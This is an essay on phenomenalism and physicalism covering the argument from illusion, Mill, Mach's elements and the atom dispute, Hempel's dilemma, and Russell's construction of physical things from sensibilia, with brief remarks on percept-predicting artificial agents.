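# Phenomenalism and Physicalism: The Philosophical Arguments and Their Bearing on Artificial Reasoners

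## Sense data, phenomenalism and the two meanings of physicalism

Phenomenalism is the view that physical objects, or statements about them, reduce to actual and possible experience. On this view, talk of a table is talk of what people see and feel, or would see and feel if they went to look. Physicalism instead starts with physical things, or the public language in which people describe them, and has to account for experience in those terms. Between the 1880s and the 1960s, philosophers tried to carry out the phenomenalist reduction in detail, and most of them gave it up.

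A designer of artificial reasoners faces a version of the same choice, between hypotheses about the inputs a machine will receive next and hypotheses about a world that contains the machine and produces those inputs. A percept-predicting agent receives a stream of symbols, called percepts, from something like a camera, and scores each hypothesis only by the probabilities that hypothesis gave to the percepts that then arrived. If one hypothesis describes a room with a table in it and another is only a rule for producing camera images, but both give every possible sequence of images the same probability, their scores will never differ. A phenomenalist would go further and say that the two hypotheses have the same content. Philosophers argued over that claim for some two and a half centuries, with regard to people rather than machines, and their arguments began with perception.

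### The argument from illusion

Common sense has it that a person who looks at a coin is aware of the coin. The argument from illusion is the traditional reason for denying this. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) comes to the following when the example is a coin seen from an angle:

1. The coin looks elliptical to the person.
2. If something looks elliptical to a person, then the person is directly aware of something that is elliptical.
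3. The coin is not elliptical.
4. So the elliptical thing is not the coin, since one and the same thing cannot both have and lack a property.
5. So the person is not directly aware of the coin.
6. The same account must hold of accurate perception as holds of illusion.
7. So nobody is ever directly aware of a coin, or of any other physical object.

Philosophers call the elliptical thing a sense datum. Accounts of sense data differ, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense-Data* describes what they share. A sense datum really exists, unlike an apple that someone wrongly believes is in the fridge. It is distinct from the act of being aware of it, it has the properties it appears to have, and being aware of it is already a kind of knowing. Most authors add that sense data are private to one person and distinct from physical objects. Theorists of knowledge wanted sense data because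 people make mistakes about coins, but if they could make none about how a coin looks, sense data would give the rest of their knowledge a foundation.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Howard Robinson named the Phenomenal Principle. C. D. Broad defended it in 1923 as an explanation of why the penny looks elliptical rather than some other shape, which is hard to understand if nothing elliptical is before the mind. H. H. Price, in 1932, thought it too obvious to need a defence. The case for step 6 is that there is a continuous range between accurate and inaccurate perceptions. As a person leans over the table, the penny's apparent shape changes gradually from an ellipse to a circle, and it would be odd if the object of awareness became an entirely different kind of thing somewhere along the way.

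Step 5 does not follow even if every premise is granted. French and Walters, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that a person might be directly aware of both the elliptical thing and the coin. The argument needs a further assumption, that awareness of one excludes awareness of the other, and it is not obvious what would support it.

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, attacked step 2 itself in lectures he gave between 1947 and 1959, which were published after his death as *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962). His chief target was A. J. Ayer. Lawlor (2017), in *Austin on Perception, Knowledge and Meaning*, quotes his remark that there is "no general answer at all" to how "looks" relates to "is". It depends on the case, and people readily accept that one thing looks different on different occasions. Locatelli, in *Sense and Sensibilia and the significance of linguistic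 phenomenology*, explains that nothing has therefore gone wrong when the coin looks elliptical from the side. The observer can tell from its changing look where the coin lies, and it would be puzzling if the coin looked the same from every position. Austin also distinguished delusions, which involve something unreal, such as pink rats, from illusions, in which a person sees something that is there, such as two equal lines of which one looks longer. He thought Ayer had confused the two, which made it seem that an illusion required a special unreal object.

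Austin had an answer to step 6 too. Things of very different kinds can look alike, he observed, as a piece of soap can look just like a lemon, so a likeness between two perceptions does not show that their objects are of one kind. (Ayer himself was moved by this objection.)

This seems enough to stop step 2. The coin looks elliptical because it is round and tilted, and round things look elliptical at that angle. That answers Broad's demand for an explanation without mentioning an ellipse in the mind. Those who find this too quick can turn to the adverbial theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* discusses alongside the sense-datum theory. An adverbialist takes "elliptical" to describe how the person senses, and so needs no elliptical object, although it is doubtful that anyone clearly understands the resulting adverbs.

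M. G. F. Martin has made a different complaint, which Locatelli takes up. So many philosophers in so many periods can hardly have accepted the Phenomenal Principle because they confused two English words. A better argument starts from the fact that, to someone who hallucinates, something does seem to be there. A person who hallucinates a coin is not aware of any coin, but may be unable to distinguish the experience by introspection from seeing one. If experiences that are indistinguishable in this way must be the same in kind, then seeing a coin is not direct awareness of a coin either. This argument does not use step 2. The soap and lemon example still gives some reason to doubt that such experiences must be the same in kind, but a defender can reply that how an experience seems to its owner is part of what the experience is, whereas the look of soap is not part of what soap is. Its conclusion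 would rule out only a simple view of seeing and gives no reason to believe in elliptical sense data.

Phenomenalists can accept that, because they need experience as a starting point and may describe it either as awareness of sense data or as a manner of sensing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the choice as making no difference to what experience can justify. The discussion below uses "sense data" for brevity.

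### Berkeley, Mill and possible experience

George Berkeley gave the first more or less explicit statement of the argument from illusion in 1713. He concluded that physical objects are collections of perceptions and that for them to exist is for someone to perceive them. An obvious objection is that a table made up of actual perceptions should vanish when the last person leaves the room and reappear when somebody comes back. Berkeley answered that God always perceives everything and so keeps the table in existence.

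In 1865, John Stuart Mill defended the reduction without the theology. He wrote that material objects are "permanent possibilities of sensation". On this view, to say that there is a table in an empty room is to say that anyone who went in would have the familiar sensations of a table. The analysis therefore has to include possible experiences as well as actual ones. Otherwise, the phenomenalist must accept either that the table stops existing when no one perceives it or that someone is always perceiving it.

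"Possible" here must mean more than logically possible, since experiences as of an elephant in the study are logically possible even when no elephant is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore prefers "obtainable", meaning that a person would in fact have the experiences under specified conditions. The possibilities are not absolutely permanent either, since objects such as tables can be destroyed.

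Unlike Berkeley's version, Mill's cannot explain why table experiences are always available in that room and elephant experiences never are. Berkeley's explanation is that God ensures it, and a common-sense realist's is that the table is there. Mill's successors can only reply that the order of experience is the most basic fact there is, and that explanation has to stop somewhere. It does, but this is an enormous and intricate fact to leave unexplained, because it includes every regularity that anyone would ordinarily explain by mentioning a physical object.

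### Three claims called phenomenalism

Someone who adopts Mill's formula may be making any of three claims, and can hold one without the others. The claim about existence is that a physical object is nothing more than actual and possible experience. The claim about meaning is that each statement about physical objects is equivalent to some statement about experience. The claim about justification is that any support for beliefs about physical objects comes from experience and the order found in it.

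John Locke came close to the claim about justification but rejected the other two, because he took his sensations to be evidence of external things that cause them. A philosopher who thinks questions about what really exists are empty can still accept the claim about meaning. Someone could also hold that the facts of experience settle every fact about tables, but doubt that anyone could ever write the translation down. So an objection to one of these claims may not refute the others.

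An argument derived from David Hume, however, does move from justification to meaning. People can learn that one thing causes another only by experiencing both, and nobody experiences what lies outside experience, so no inference from experience to external causes could be justified. But people plainly know that there are tables, so what they know must be something about experience itself. The weak point is the opening premise. Scientists infer causes they have not observed when those causes best explain what they have observed, and a realist of Locke's sort claims that we can infer tables in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even if the realist is wrong about this, the result seems to support scepticism about tables rather than a change in what "table" means.

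### What reduction by definition demands

Anyone who defends the claim about meaning has to show, for example, that some sentence that mentions only experience means the same as "there is a brown table in the study."

Sameness of meaning is a strict standard. In plane geometry, a triangle with three equal sides must also have three equal angles, and the reverse, yet a pupil may understand both descriptions and wonder whether they apply to the same triangles. A phenomenalist might reasonably settle for sameness of truth conditions, which requires that there be no possible circumstance in which one sentence is true and the other false. Any weaker standard would let in mere correlations. Even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, talk about hearts is not talk about kidneys. One possible case in which the table is there and the sentence about experience is false, or the reverse, is therefore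 enough to refute a proposed definition.

The defining sentence must also contain no physical vocabulary. "If someone walked into the study, she would have brown-table sensations" mentions a person, a walk and a study, which are as physical as the table. The phenomenalist has to replace each of these terms with a description of the sensations that would mark the approach to that room. If the replacement mentions further physical objects, they need definitions too, and the definition fails if such terms can never be eliminated.

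### Physicalism about language and physicalism about the world

The word "physicalism" entered philosophy in the 1930s with Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, members of the Vienna Circle. They used it for a thesis about language, that every scientific statement can be expressed in a public language about things in space and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) warns that the two may not have understood the thesis the same way, but a common reading is that every statement has the same meaning as some physical statement. On that reading, the physicalist has to translate statements about experience into statements about physical things, while the phenomenalist has to do the reverse. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the natural objection that "Rudolph is anxious" is unlikely to mean the same as any sentence about Rudolph's physical makeup. Sameness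 of meaning also runs both ways, so a full set of translations between the two vocabularies would not show which of them was basic.

Later philosophers, including W. V. Quine, turned physicalism back into a thesis about the world, namely that everything is physical or is determined by the physical facts. David Lewis explained this kind of determination with a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or no dot at each point, so two pictures can't differ in symmetry without differing in a dot somewhere. Philosophers say that the symmetry *supervenes* on the dots. Physicalism about the world then requires that any possible world that is a physical duplicate of ours be a duplicate in every respect, including its minds and law courts.

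Whether a picture is cluttered can supervene on its dots even if nobody defines "cluttered" in terms of dots. Similarly, a court's power over lower courts may supervene on physical facts even if no physical description means the same thing. The supervenience thesis therefore doesn't require translation into physical terms, but some think it is too weak. A dualist could accept it while holding that minds are distinct from bodies but necessarily tied to them, so many physicalists now regard supervenience as necessary for their view but not sufficient.

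Another difficulty concerns the word "physical". Carl Hempel raised it against the thesis about language, asking which period's physics supplies the vocabulary. Eighteenth-century physics had a term for caloric fluid, which does not exist, and today's physics will change too. Others applied the point to the thesis about the world, where it is called Hempel's dilemma. If the physical is whatever current physics describes, physicalism is probably false. Current physics is certainly unfinished and probably wrong in places, and some property it omits may not depend on anything it includes. If the physical is whatever an ideal, finished physics would describe, nobody knows what physicalism claims, because nobody knows that physics. That physics might even include mental properties among its basic ones.

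In *Hempel's Dilemma*, Daniel Stoljar denies that these are the only options. Medieval physicists explained the flight of a thrown stone by its impetus, a power that the thrower imparts to it. Nothing has impetus, so it appears in neither current nor ideal physics, but it is still a physical property. Being physical therefore cannot consist in appearing in either one. The example seems right, but it leaves open what makes a theory a physical theory.

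Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, still defines physicalism by theories of physics but changes the relation between those theories and the other sciences. He observes that any empirical theory sorts regions of space and time into classes. Two regions belong to the same class if the theory's models fit what is observable in both equally. One theory supervenes on another if the other sorts at least as finely. If meteorology supervenes on physics, for example, and puts a storm and a calm in different classes, physics must separate them too. Gyenis claims that the present special sciences, including psychology, supervene in this sense on present physics and will also supervene on future physics.

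Present physics can meet this condition even though it is incomplete, because it only has to draw the distinctions that the other sciences now draw. For future physics, Gyenis relies on the historical record. He argues that later physical theories keep the distinctions that earlier ones made, even when they discard the earlier entities. If that pattern continues, whatever supervenes on present physics will supervene on its successors. The argument is only as strong as this induction. Gyenis's physicalism is also safer because it claims less. It concerns which regions theories can distinguish, and leaves open whether everything that exists is physical.

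## Mach's elements of sensation

Mill treated the order of experience as a basic fact. Ernst Mach (1838–1916), an Austrian physicist who also experimented on sight, hearing and balance, made describing that order the whole task of science. In *The Analysis of Sensations* (1886), he held that scientists should find out how experiences are connected without at once trying to explain why. He did not consider himself a philosopher. He wanted a point of view for physics that he could keep when he turned to physiology or psychology.

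In 1865 Mach noticed two distinct bands on a spinning disc with black and white sectors, which should have blurred into a grey that grew lighter towards the centre. Gori and Guzzardi explain in *Ernst Mach* that researchers usually put such effects down to errors of judgement. Mach traced the bands to the retina, where each point interacts with its neighbours, so that the eye exaggerates any spot that is brighter or darker than its surroundings, and the bands follow from the disc and the eye as regularly as the grey does.

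Mach takes the same view of illusions in general. A pencil half under water looks crooked and feels straight. For Mach, the crooked look and the straight feel are two facts that hold under different conditions, and neither is more real than the other. The only mistake is to overlook the water and expect the pencil to feel crooked too. He therefore sees no need to posit a crooked sense datum, or a real pencil hidden behind the look and the feel.

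### Bodies and selves as groups of elements

Mach called colours, sounds, temperatures, pressures, spaces and times *elements* because nobody had yet analysed experience any further, though he allowed that somebody might. For Mach, a body is a fairly stable group of elements. His writing table may stand in bright or dim light, pick up an ink stain, or lose a leg and get a new one, but most of the group stays the same from day to day, so a single name for the whole is convenient.

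People then take the name to stand for something beyond the group. Mach thinks they do this because they can remove any single feature of the table and still recognise it, so they imagine that they could remove all the features and still have something left, the "thing-in-itself", Kant's term for an unknowable object behind the appearances. This is a bad inference. A choir can carry on without any one of its singers, but not without all of them. Exposing the mistake does not prove that there are no things-in-themselves, though. For that, Mach relies on the further point that an object with no features anyone could sense would have no use in any science.

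Mach sorts the elements into three groups. A B C stand for the elements of bodies in general. K L M stand for the observer's own body, which is one body among others but has some peculiarities. For instance, the observer sees only part of it, without the head. α β γ stand for memories, volitions and the like. People draw the line between self and world sometimes on one side of K L M and sometimes on the other, and Mach thinks the line has only practical value. He holds that the self, like a body, is a fairly stable group of elements. "I have the sensation green" means that green occurs along with certain other elements, such as memories, and no separate owner has them. Other people's bodies are K′ L′ M′. An observer infers their feelings, α′ β′ γ′, by analogy, much as a physicist who finds all but one of the properties of a current-carrying wire infers the last.

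### One colour in physics and in psychology

Mach's best example is a white ball, which he considers first under different lamps and then as seen by an observer who has taken santonin, a drug that tints vision yellow.

| Light | Observer's eye | Colour of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Normal | White |
| Sodium lamp | Normal | Yellow |
| Lithium lamp | Normal | Red |
| Ordinary | Affected by santonin | Yellow |

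In symbols, the colour is *c* = *f*(*L*, *S*, *E*), where *L* is the light, *S* the surface of the ball and *E* the state of the eye and its nerves. A physicist keeps *E* constant and finds out how *c* varies with *L* and *S*, while a physiologist or psychologist keeps *L* and *S* constant and varies *E*. Both study the same *c*. Mach calls it a physical object when we consider its dependence on the lamp, and a sensation when we consider its dependence on the retina. *L*, *S* and *E* also stand for elements, such as the glow of the flame or what an anatomist sees of the retina, rather than for substances behind the colour, so the formula relates elements only to one another.

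Mach thought such formulas contained everything of value in the older ideas of substance and cause. His definition of mass shows how this works for substance. Newton had described mass as a quantity of matter. Mach instead considers two bodies, A and B, that act on each other and so accelerate in opposite directions. If φ is the size of A's acceleration and φ′ the size of B's, then by definition

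*m*<sub>B</sub> / *m*<sub>A</sub> = φ / φ′.

Under Mach's definition of mass, if bodies A and B act only on each other and A accelerates three times as much as B, then B has three times A's mass. The definition does not refer to any matter inside B, and a body has mass only in comparison with other bodies.

Causes are harder to replace with dependences, because a barometer's reading varies with the weather, but moving the needle cannot bring on a storm. Mach can reply that this is also a fact about dependence, since the reading and the weather stop varying together when someone moves the needle by hand. Causes would then be a wider set of dependences that includes what happens when people interfere. The reply seems good, although a realist will say that the wider set is only evidence of a cause.

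### Economy of thought

On this view a law of physics is a compact record of dependences. When light passes from air into water, it bends by an amount that depends on the angle at which it arrives. A physicist could list the angles in a long table. But if *i* is the angle in the air and *r* the angle in the water, both measured from the perpendicular, sin *i* / sin *r* is always the same number, so anyone who knows that number can rebuild the table. Mach called this the economy of thought. In words that Gori and Guzzardi quote, science aims to present the facts as fully as possible "with the least possible expenditure of thought". Newton's law of gravitation is a larger economy of the same sort, because it replaced Kepler's three laws of planetary motion. Mach gave such a law no more reality than the facts it summarises. *The philosophical roots of Ernst Mach's economy of thought* therefore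 treats him as a realist about the elements and an anti-realist about laws.

A summary covers only the cases that went into it, however, and the law of refraction is useful because it also covers angles that nobody has tried. Mach needs a reason to expect the shortest summary of past cases to fit the next one. His answer was Darwinian. Ideas compete, and experience eliminates the ones that lead people to expect the wrong things. This may well explain why the laws that people now hold have worked so far. But endlessly many formulas agree with every measurement to date and disagree about tomorrow's, and they have all survived equally well. Economy is then the only ground for choosing among them, and Mach gives no argument that nature favours economical formulas. (Designers of artificial predictors face the same choice when they give simpler hypotheses a higher initial probability.)

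### Phenomenalist or neutral monist?

Many of Mach's readers, friendly and hostile, have taken him for a phenomenalist, and they have plenty of text to cite. He says that the world "consists only of our sensations", that complexes of sensations make up bodies, and that even spaces and times are sensations. Preston (2021), in *Phenomenalism, or Neutral Monism, in Mach's Analysis of Sensations?*, finds one of Mach's examples especially awkward. In it, a white ball turns yellow when somebody swallows a drug. The drug only makes the ball look yellow, so Mach's argument seems to require that the ball is identical with how it looks.

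Bertrand Russell classed Mach among the neutral monists, who hold that mental and physical things differ only in arrangement and context, not intrinsically. The textual evidence for this reading is at least as clear. Mach warns that the elements are sensations only in their dependence on K L M, and that in another relation they are "at the same time physical objects". He says the green of a leaf does not change when an investigator turns from one dependence to the other. In a 1901 preface he complained that readers had given some passages a one-sided idealist meaning he never intended, and he also distanced himself from Mill's permanent possibilities of sensation. A neutral monist can accept that the ball's colour depends on the eye without accepting that the colour is mental.

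Preston favours this reading. Erik Banks did too, but he went further and found in Mach, mostly in unpublished notes, elements that are nobody's sensations, much like the unsensed items from which Russell later built physical things. Preston replies that such elements would have physical connections but no psychological ones, and so would not be neutral. Mach also says in *The Analysis of Sensations* that K L M always help to determine A B C, which makes it hard to allow for a colour without an eye. Every interpretation has difficulty with another passage, where Mach writes that the facts would not change if people regarded all the data as contents of consciousness, or all of them as physical.

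The neutral monist reading of Mach's elements seems right. Mach states it where he explains his terms, and the evidence against it comes mostly from looser remarks. But he could still have been a phenomenalist, because phenomenalism does not require that experience be purely mental. All his published examples of elements are things that people experience. Unless he also accepted unsensed elements, he was a phenomenalist as well as a neutral monist, and he faces Mill's difficulty about the table in the empty room.

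### The dispute over atoms

Nobody in Mach's day could see an atom, but physicists used atoms to explain heat and the behaviour of gases. Mach started out as an atomist. By 1863, according to the encyclopedia article *Mach, Ernst*, he regarded the atomic hypothesis as a kind of *regula falsi*, the method in arithmetic of starting from a false guess and using the error to correct it. In the 1870s he became less sympathetic to the hypothesis. His main objection, as Gori and Guzzardi describe it, was that physicists should not give unobservable things the properties of observable ones. He considered atoms superfluous as long as physicists could describe the facts without them.

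That objection leaves room for later evidence. But Mach sometimes made the stronger claim that atoms were by definition things-in-themselves and beyond any possible experiment. On that view, no evidence could count in their favour.

The Berlin physicist Max Planck attacked Mach in a lecture at Leiden on 9 December 1908, *Die Einheit des physikalischen Weltbildes* ("The Unity of the Physical World-Picture"). He argued that physicists had made progress by removing the human senses from their theories. They had once divided their subject into light, sound and heat, according to how people sense each, and were now bringing these together under common laws. Planck wrote that the advantage of the resulting picture was "nothing other than unity", which held for all places and times and for all scientists, nations and cultures (translated in *The Mach-Planck Polemics*, 1992). He also claimed that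 physicists know the weight of a hydrogen atom in the same way as they know the weight of the moon, which cannot be put on a balance either.

The appeal to unity is a weak objection to Mach, because his principle of economy also favours one law over three. The comparison with the moon is a stronger objection. Mach could reply that people see the moon but not atoms, but astronomers had calculated a mass for Neptune before anyone identified it through a telescope, and he would hardly have called Neptune superfluous.

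In his 1910 answer to Planck, Mach denied, as Preston reports, that he interpreted sensations in the purely subjective way Planck supposed. He also said that if physicists required belief in the reality of atoms, he would rather leave their company than give up his freedom of thought. Planck replied the same year and repeated his charge that Mach's theory had produced no results in physics. This was unfair, since Einstein credited Mach's criticism of absolute space with helping him towards relativity. Frank (1917), in *Die Bedeutung der physikalischen Erkenntnistheorie Machs für das Geistesleben der Gegenwart*, argued that the two men really disagreed about what a successful theory is. Planck thought it was a newly discovered piece of reality, while Mach thought it was a set of statements that connect sensations.

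Meanwhile the evidence had changed. Small grains in water jiggle about without stopping, which is called Brownian motion. In 1905 Einstein worked out how far a grain should wander if molecules of water were knocking it from all sides. Along any one direction, the average of the squared distance after a time *t* should be

⟨*x*²⟩ = *RTt* / (3π*ηaN*),

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature, *η* the viscosity of the water, *a* the radius of the grain and *N* the number of molecules in a standard quantity of any substance, the mole. A grain a thousandth of a millimetre across should typically move about six times its own width in a minute. If water were continuous, *N* would in effect be infinite and the grain would stay put.

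Experimenters could measure everything in the formula except *N*, so they could use it to calculate *N*. From 1908 Jean Perrin did this in Paris with grains of gamboge, a plant resin. He also counted the grains at different heights in water and calculated *N* from how quickly they thinned out towards the top. Both methods gave roughly 7 × 10²³ (the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³). By 1913 he could list about a dozen ways of finding *N*, including some based on radioactivity and the blue of the sky, and the results roughly agreed. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had also rejected atoms, had accepted them by 1909, but Mach never did so in print.

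Perrin's results refute the claim that atoms lie beyond any possible experiment. They also count against Mach's milder objection by his own standard of economy, since he was wrong about which theory was economical. Atomic theory uses a single number to connect the wandering of grains and the colour of the sky, which would otherwise be separate facts, each with its own constant. Mach had once thought that physicists could always translate the results of atomic theory into some other conception, but nobody had one that connected these facts as economically.

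Perrin's results are compatible with phenomenalism. He saw grains through a microscope but never saw a molecule, so a phenomenalist can still say that Perrin's theory describes how such observations are related. But the phenomenalist then has no explanation for the agreement among a dozen methods. A realist says that the methods agree because they all count the same molecules. A phenomenalist has to accept the agreement as one more basic fact about the order of experience, and a much more surprising one than the regular reappearance of a table.

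## Russell's construction of things from sensibilia and perspectives

Bertrand Russell, a British philosopher and mathematical logician, found it hard to understand how observation could test physics, since nobody sees a molecule. People learn that smoke goes with fire by observing the two together, but when a molecule is supposed to go with a patch of colour, they observe only the patch. In *The Relation of Sense-Data to Physics* (1914), Russell saw two possible solutions. Physicists could assume, without evidence from experience, that sense data have causes of a certain sort, or they could define physical objects in terms of sense data, so that there was no separate object left to find. He preferred definition because he wanted physics to depend on observation alone.

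Mach had already said that bodies are groups of elements, but not exactly which groups. A physicist uses equations to calculate the colour an observer will see, given a lamp, a ball and an eye. Russell wanted to solve these equations in the other direction and obtain the lamp and the ball from the colours.

### Constructions in place of inferences

Russell's maxim was "Wherever possible, logical constructions are to be substituted for inferred entities." He took the method from mathematics and credited his collaborator Alfred North Whitehead with the idea of using it in physics.

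The square root of 2 is an example. No fraction has a square of exactly 2, but the squares of fractions can come as close to 2 as anyone likes. Mathematicians used to infer, without proof, that a further number lay at the limit. Later mathematicians define √2 as a class of fractions, such as all the positive fractions whose squares are less than 2. With suitable rules for adding and multiplying such classes, this class has all the properties √2 was supposed to have, and anyone who accepts fractions and classes must accept that it exists.

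To treat a table in the same way, a philosopher lists the properties a table must have if what people say about tables is to be true, and then builds something with those properties out of less doubtful items. There may still be a substance underneath the table's appearances. Russell doesn't deny it, but he has no use for it. (Carnap later adopted the maxim, though he started from whole experiences rather than separate patches and noises.)

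### Sensibilia

Sense data are too few to make up a table, because most of the time nobody is looking at it. Russell therefore introduced *sensibilia* (singular *sensibile*), items of the same kind as sense data that need not be data to anyone. A sensibile becomes a sense datum when somebody becomes aware of it, as a man becomes a husband when he marries. There are no sense data without awareness, but it doesn't follow that a sensibile begins to exist only when somebody becomes aware of it.

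Russell held that a patch of colour could exist unseen, because only the awareness of it is mental. The colour a wall appears to have depends on the observer's eyes and brain, but he argued that this doesn't make the colour mental, just as its dependence on fog or tinted glass in between doesn't. He thought that if a complete human body could exist without a mind, all the patches would still be there and only the awareness would be missing.

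Mach always counted the observer's body among the conditions of a colour. Russell supposed that a table presents some appearance even where there is no eye. A visitor to that place would see a different appearance, because her eyes and brain would contribute to it. He also thought that what a person sees probably changes or ceases to exist when she looks away. In his 1915 paper *The Ultimate Constituents of Matter*, Russell rejected the common assumption that anything physical must last, which had made it hard to regard such brief appearances as physical.

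### From private spaces to a space of perspectives

A penny can look circular to one person and elliptical to another, which Broad (1915) counted against common sense in *Phenomenalism*. If both looks are physical, they seem to compete for the same place. Russell once thought this objection irrefutable, but he came to think that it misuses the word "place". He assumed that the things in and around a place make it the place it is. As far as anyone can discover, two people never share a sense datum, so their visual worlds have no contents in common and therefore no shared places. The circle and the ellipse are thus in different people's private spaces.

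Russell next has to construct one public space from many private ones. He calls everything that appears from one point of view a *perspective*, whether or not anyone occupies it. Two perspectives never contain the same sensibile, but they may contain similar ones in a similar arrangement, such as a round patch on a brown patch beside a yellow one. An observer who moves about or listens to other people can match the sensibilia in one perspective with those in another. The matched sensibilia are appearances of one thing, and the differences between them order the perspectives.

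Suppose the thing is a penny. Russell collects all the perspectives in which it looks circular and arranges them by how large it looks. By definition, they form a straight line, and the penny is nearer to the perspectives in which it looks larger. (Someone who already believes in ordinary space would say that the line runs straight out from the face of the coin.) He then collects the perspectives in which the penny looks like a thin strip. These form a plane, because a person can look at a coin edge-on from any side. The perspectives in which it looks elliptical fill the rest of the space.

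The penny's apparent size and flattening fix only two of the three dimensions, since a plain disc looks much the same from every side at a given height and distance. The design on the coin or the objects around it must supply the third. Russell also relies on the empirical fact that using a chair or a lamp instead of the penny would give the same order of perspectives. Otherwise different objects would give different spaces, and there would be no single space of physics.

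Russell locates the penny using two lines of perspectives. One is the line of circular views, and the other is any line of edge-on views along which the strip steadily grows. Both lines end before they meet, because a penny that touches the eye no longer presents a visual appearance. Russell therefore imagines the penny removed and extends each line by means of other pennies further along. The two lines then meet in a single perspective, which he defines as the place where the penny is.

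Three numbers pick out a perspective and three more pick out a position within it, so the whole arrangement has six dimensions. The three-dimensional space of perspectives serves as the space of physics, and heads have places in it just as pennies do. Russell can therefore interpret the claim that a person's private world is inside her head to mean that her perspective lies in the region where her head is.

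### Things and their matter

Russell defined a thing as the class of all its appearances, including any that nobody senses. Suppose a penny lies on a table near a lamp, with one observer at the door, another leaning over the table, and an empty chair.

| Point of view | The penny | The lamp |
|---|---|---|
| At the door | Narrow ellipse | Small yellow patch |
| Over the table | Circle | Large yellow patch |
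| Empty chair | Wider ellipse, unsensed | Medium yellow patch, unsensed |

Each row belongs to one perspective and each column to one thing, so every appearance has two places. The narrow ellipse appears *from* the door and *at* the place where the penny is. Psychologists are more interested in the place from which it appears, so the ellipse seems to them to be subjective and located where the observer is. Physicists are more interested in the place at which it appears, and take it to be out on the table. Mach had said that physicists and psychologists study the same colour in different relations, and Russell's geometry specifies those relations.

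Russell held that a thing changes only if there are changes among its appearances no matter how close to it one gets. This was his answer to the objection that, if a penny is the class of its appearances, a person could change it by shutting her eyes. Shutting her eyes removes an appearance at some distance from the penny and leaves the nearer ones as they were.

Nearer appearances also depend less on whatever lies in between, such as mist. Russell therefore proposed that the matter of a thing is the limit of its appearances as their distance from it decreases. This resembles the old account of √2 as the limit of an endless series of fractions, except that nobody has appearances of a penny from very small distances. Russell admitted that sense data provide no such limit and that the definition needed further work.

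### Are the unsensed appearances an economy?

Russell wanted to replace inferred entities with constructions, but sensibilia that no one senses, and the unoccupied perspectives they belong to, are themselves inferred. In *Russell's external world*, Nusenoff (1978) attributes to W. T. Stace and R. J. Hirst the objection that inferring these is no safer than inferring physical objects, so the theory's economy is illusory. Russell had called them a "hypothetical scaffolding" that he might be able to remove once the theory was complete. He had also made it a rule that inferred things should resemble what is given whenever possible.

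Nusenoff defends Russell on the ground that physical objects are unobservable by nature, whereas unsensed sensibilia just happen to go unobserved. That is not quite right, because nobody could have sensed the very appearance that went unsensed. If someone had sat in the chair, her eyes and brain would have helped to produce a different one. Unsensed sensibilia do resemble sense-data, and inferring more things of a familiar kind takes less evidence than inferring something wholly new, but they are still inferred. If Russell did without them, the table in the empty room would again consist of Mill's possibilities of sensation.

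### Which appearances belong together

Russell also had to say which appearances belong to the same penny without presupposing the penny. He used physics to do this, defining physical things as "those series of appearances whose matter obeys the laws of physics". Similarity alone would not be enough, because two pennies can look more alike than two views of one penny. Gradual change would not be enough either, since one can pass by imperceptible steps from one drop of the sea to any other.

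Even the timing of appearances depends on such laws. Suppose A shouts to B, B shouts back at once, and A hears the reply two seconds after his own shout. If two people always heard the same shout simultaneously, B's shout would be simultaneous with both A's shout and A's hearing of the reply, which are two seconds apart. Russell instead places B's hearing halfway between these two events, which amounts to assuming a speed for sound.

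Russell's definition need not be circular, even though it uses physics to sort experience and the construction was supposed to show how experience supports physics. An observer can begin with rough groups of appearances, look for laws that fit them, and regroup the appearances where the laws fail, much as people solving a crossword use each tentative answer to test the others. Whether any grouping fits simple laws is a question of fact, and experience might have been too chaotic for one to exist. The definition does require that only one grouping work, since otherwise there would be no fact about whether two appearances belonged to the same thing. Russell thought this uniqueness very difficult to prove and assumed it.

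### Other people and hallucinations

A person knows about other people's perspectives mainly from what they tell her, and she hears their voices as her own sense data. Russell would have liked to do without their perspectives, but expected that those "in whom the human affections are stronger than the desire for logical economy" would object. A lone observer could walk round a penny and collect perspectives, but only one at a time, so she would have to assume that the penny did not change in the meantime. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) recalled that he had given up trying to construct matter "out of experienced data alone".

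In 1914 Russell supported the belief in other minds by analogy, as Mach had done. *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) contains a better version of the argument. A short woman in a crowd hears a burst of cheering, and only afterwards sees the election result on a screen. She knows from her own case that people cheer after they see such a result. She saw it too late for that to explain the cheering, so the others probably had perceptions that she did not. Russell thought this inference as good as the inductions people use to predict their own future experiences. It could be wrong on a given occasion, but is unlikely to be wrong every time.

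Russell also gave hallucinations and dreams a place in his system. In his example, a banging door causes a dream of a naval battle, and he says the whole dream is an appearance of the door. He held that the ships in the dream are as much given as anything in waking life and have places in the dreamer's private space. They differ from ordinary appearances because they do not fit with her past and future experiences or with other people's perspectives, and her mistake is to infer physical ships from them.

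This is a strange claim if similarity is what makes two items appearances of one thing, because battleships don't look like a door. Russell can defend it only by using causal laws to group appearances into things. His method also doesn't help someone whose hallucinations are perfectly coherent. If her friends deny that she sees anything, she can conclude that she is mad or that they are lying, and Russell found no theoretical way for her to decide. But a realist has no better advice for her, so this is hardly an objection to the construction.

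### Physical events as causes

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell dropped the distinction between awareness and its object, and with it the terms "sense datum" and "sensibile". According to Nusenoff, he also again believed that physical objects were more than constructions. He admitted that this belief was a prejudice from the standpoint of pure logic, but he kept it because it simplified the laws of physics.

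By 1927 Russell had arguments for it. In *The Analysis of Matter*, he first sets out the best phenomenalist theory he could devise, on which only percepts (the things people actually perceive) exist. Geometers say that parallel lines meet at an "ideal" point, a convenient way to talk about a family of lines that do not meet. A phenomenalist can similarly fill the gaps between actual percepts with "ideal" ones, as shorthand for the laws that actual percepts obey. Russell conceded that this preserves everything in physics for which there is evidence.

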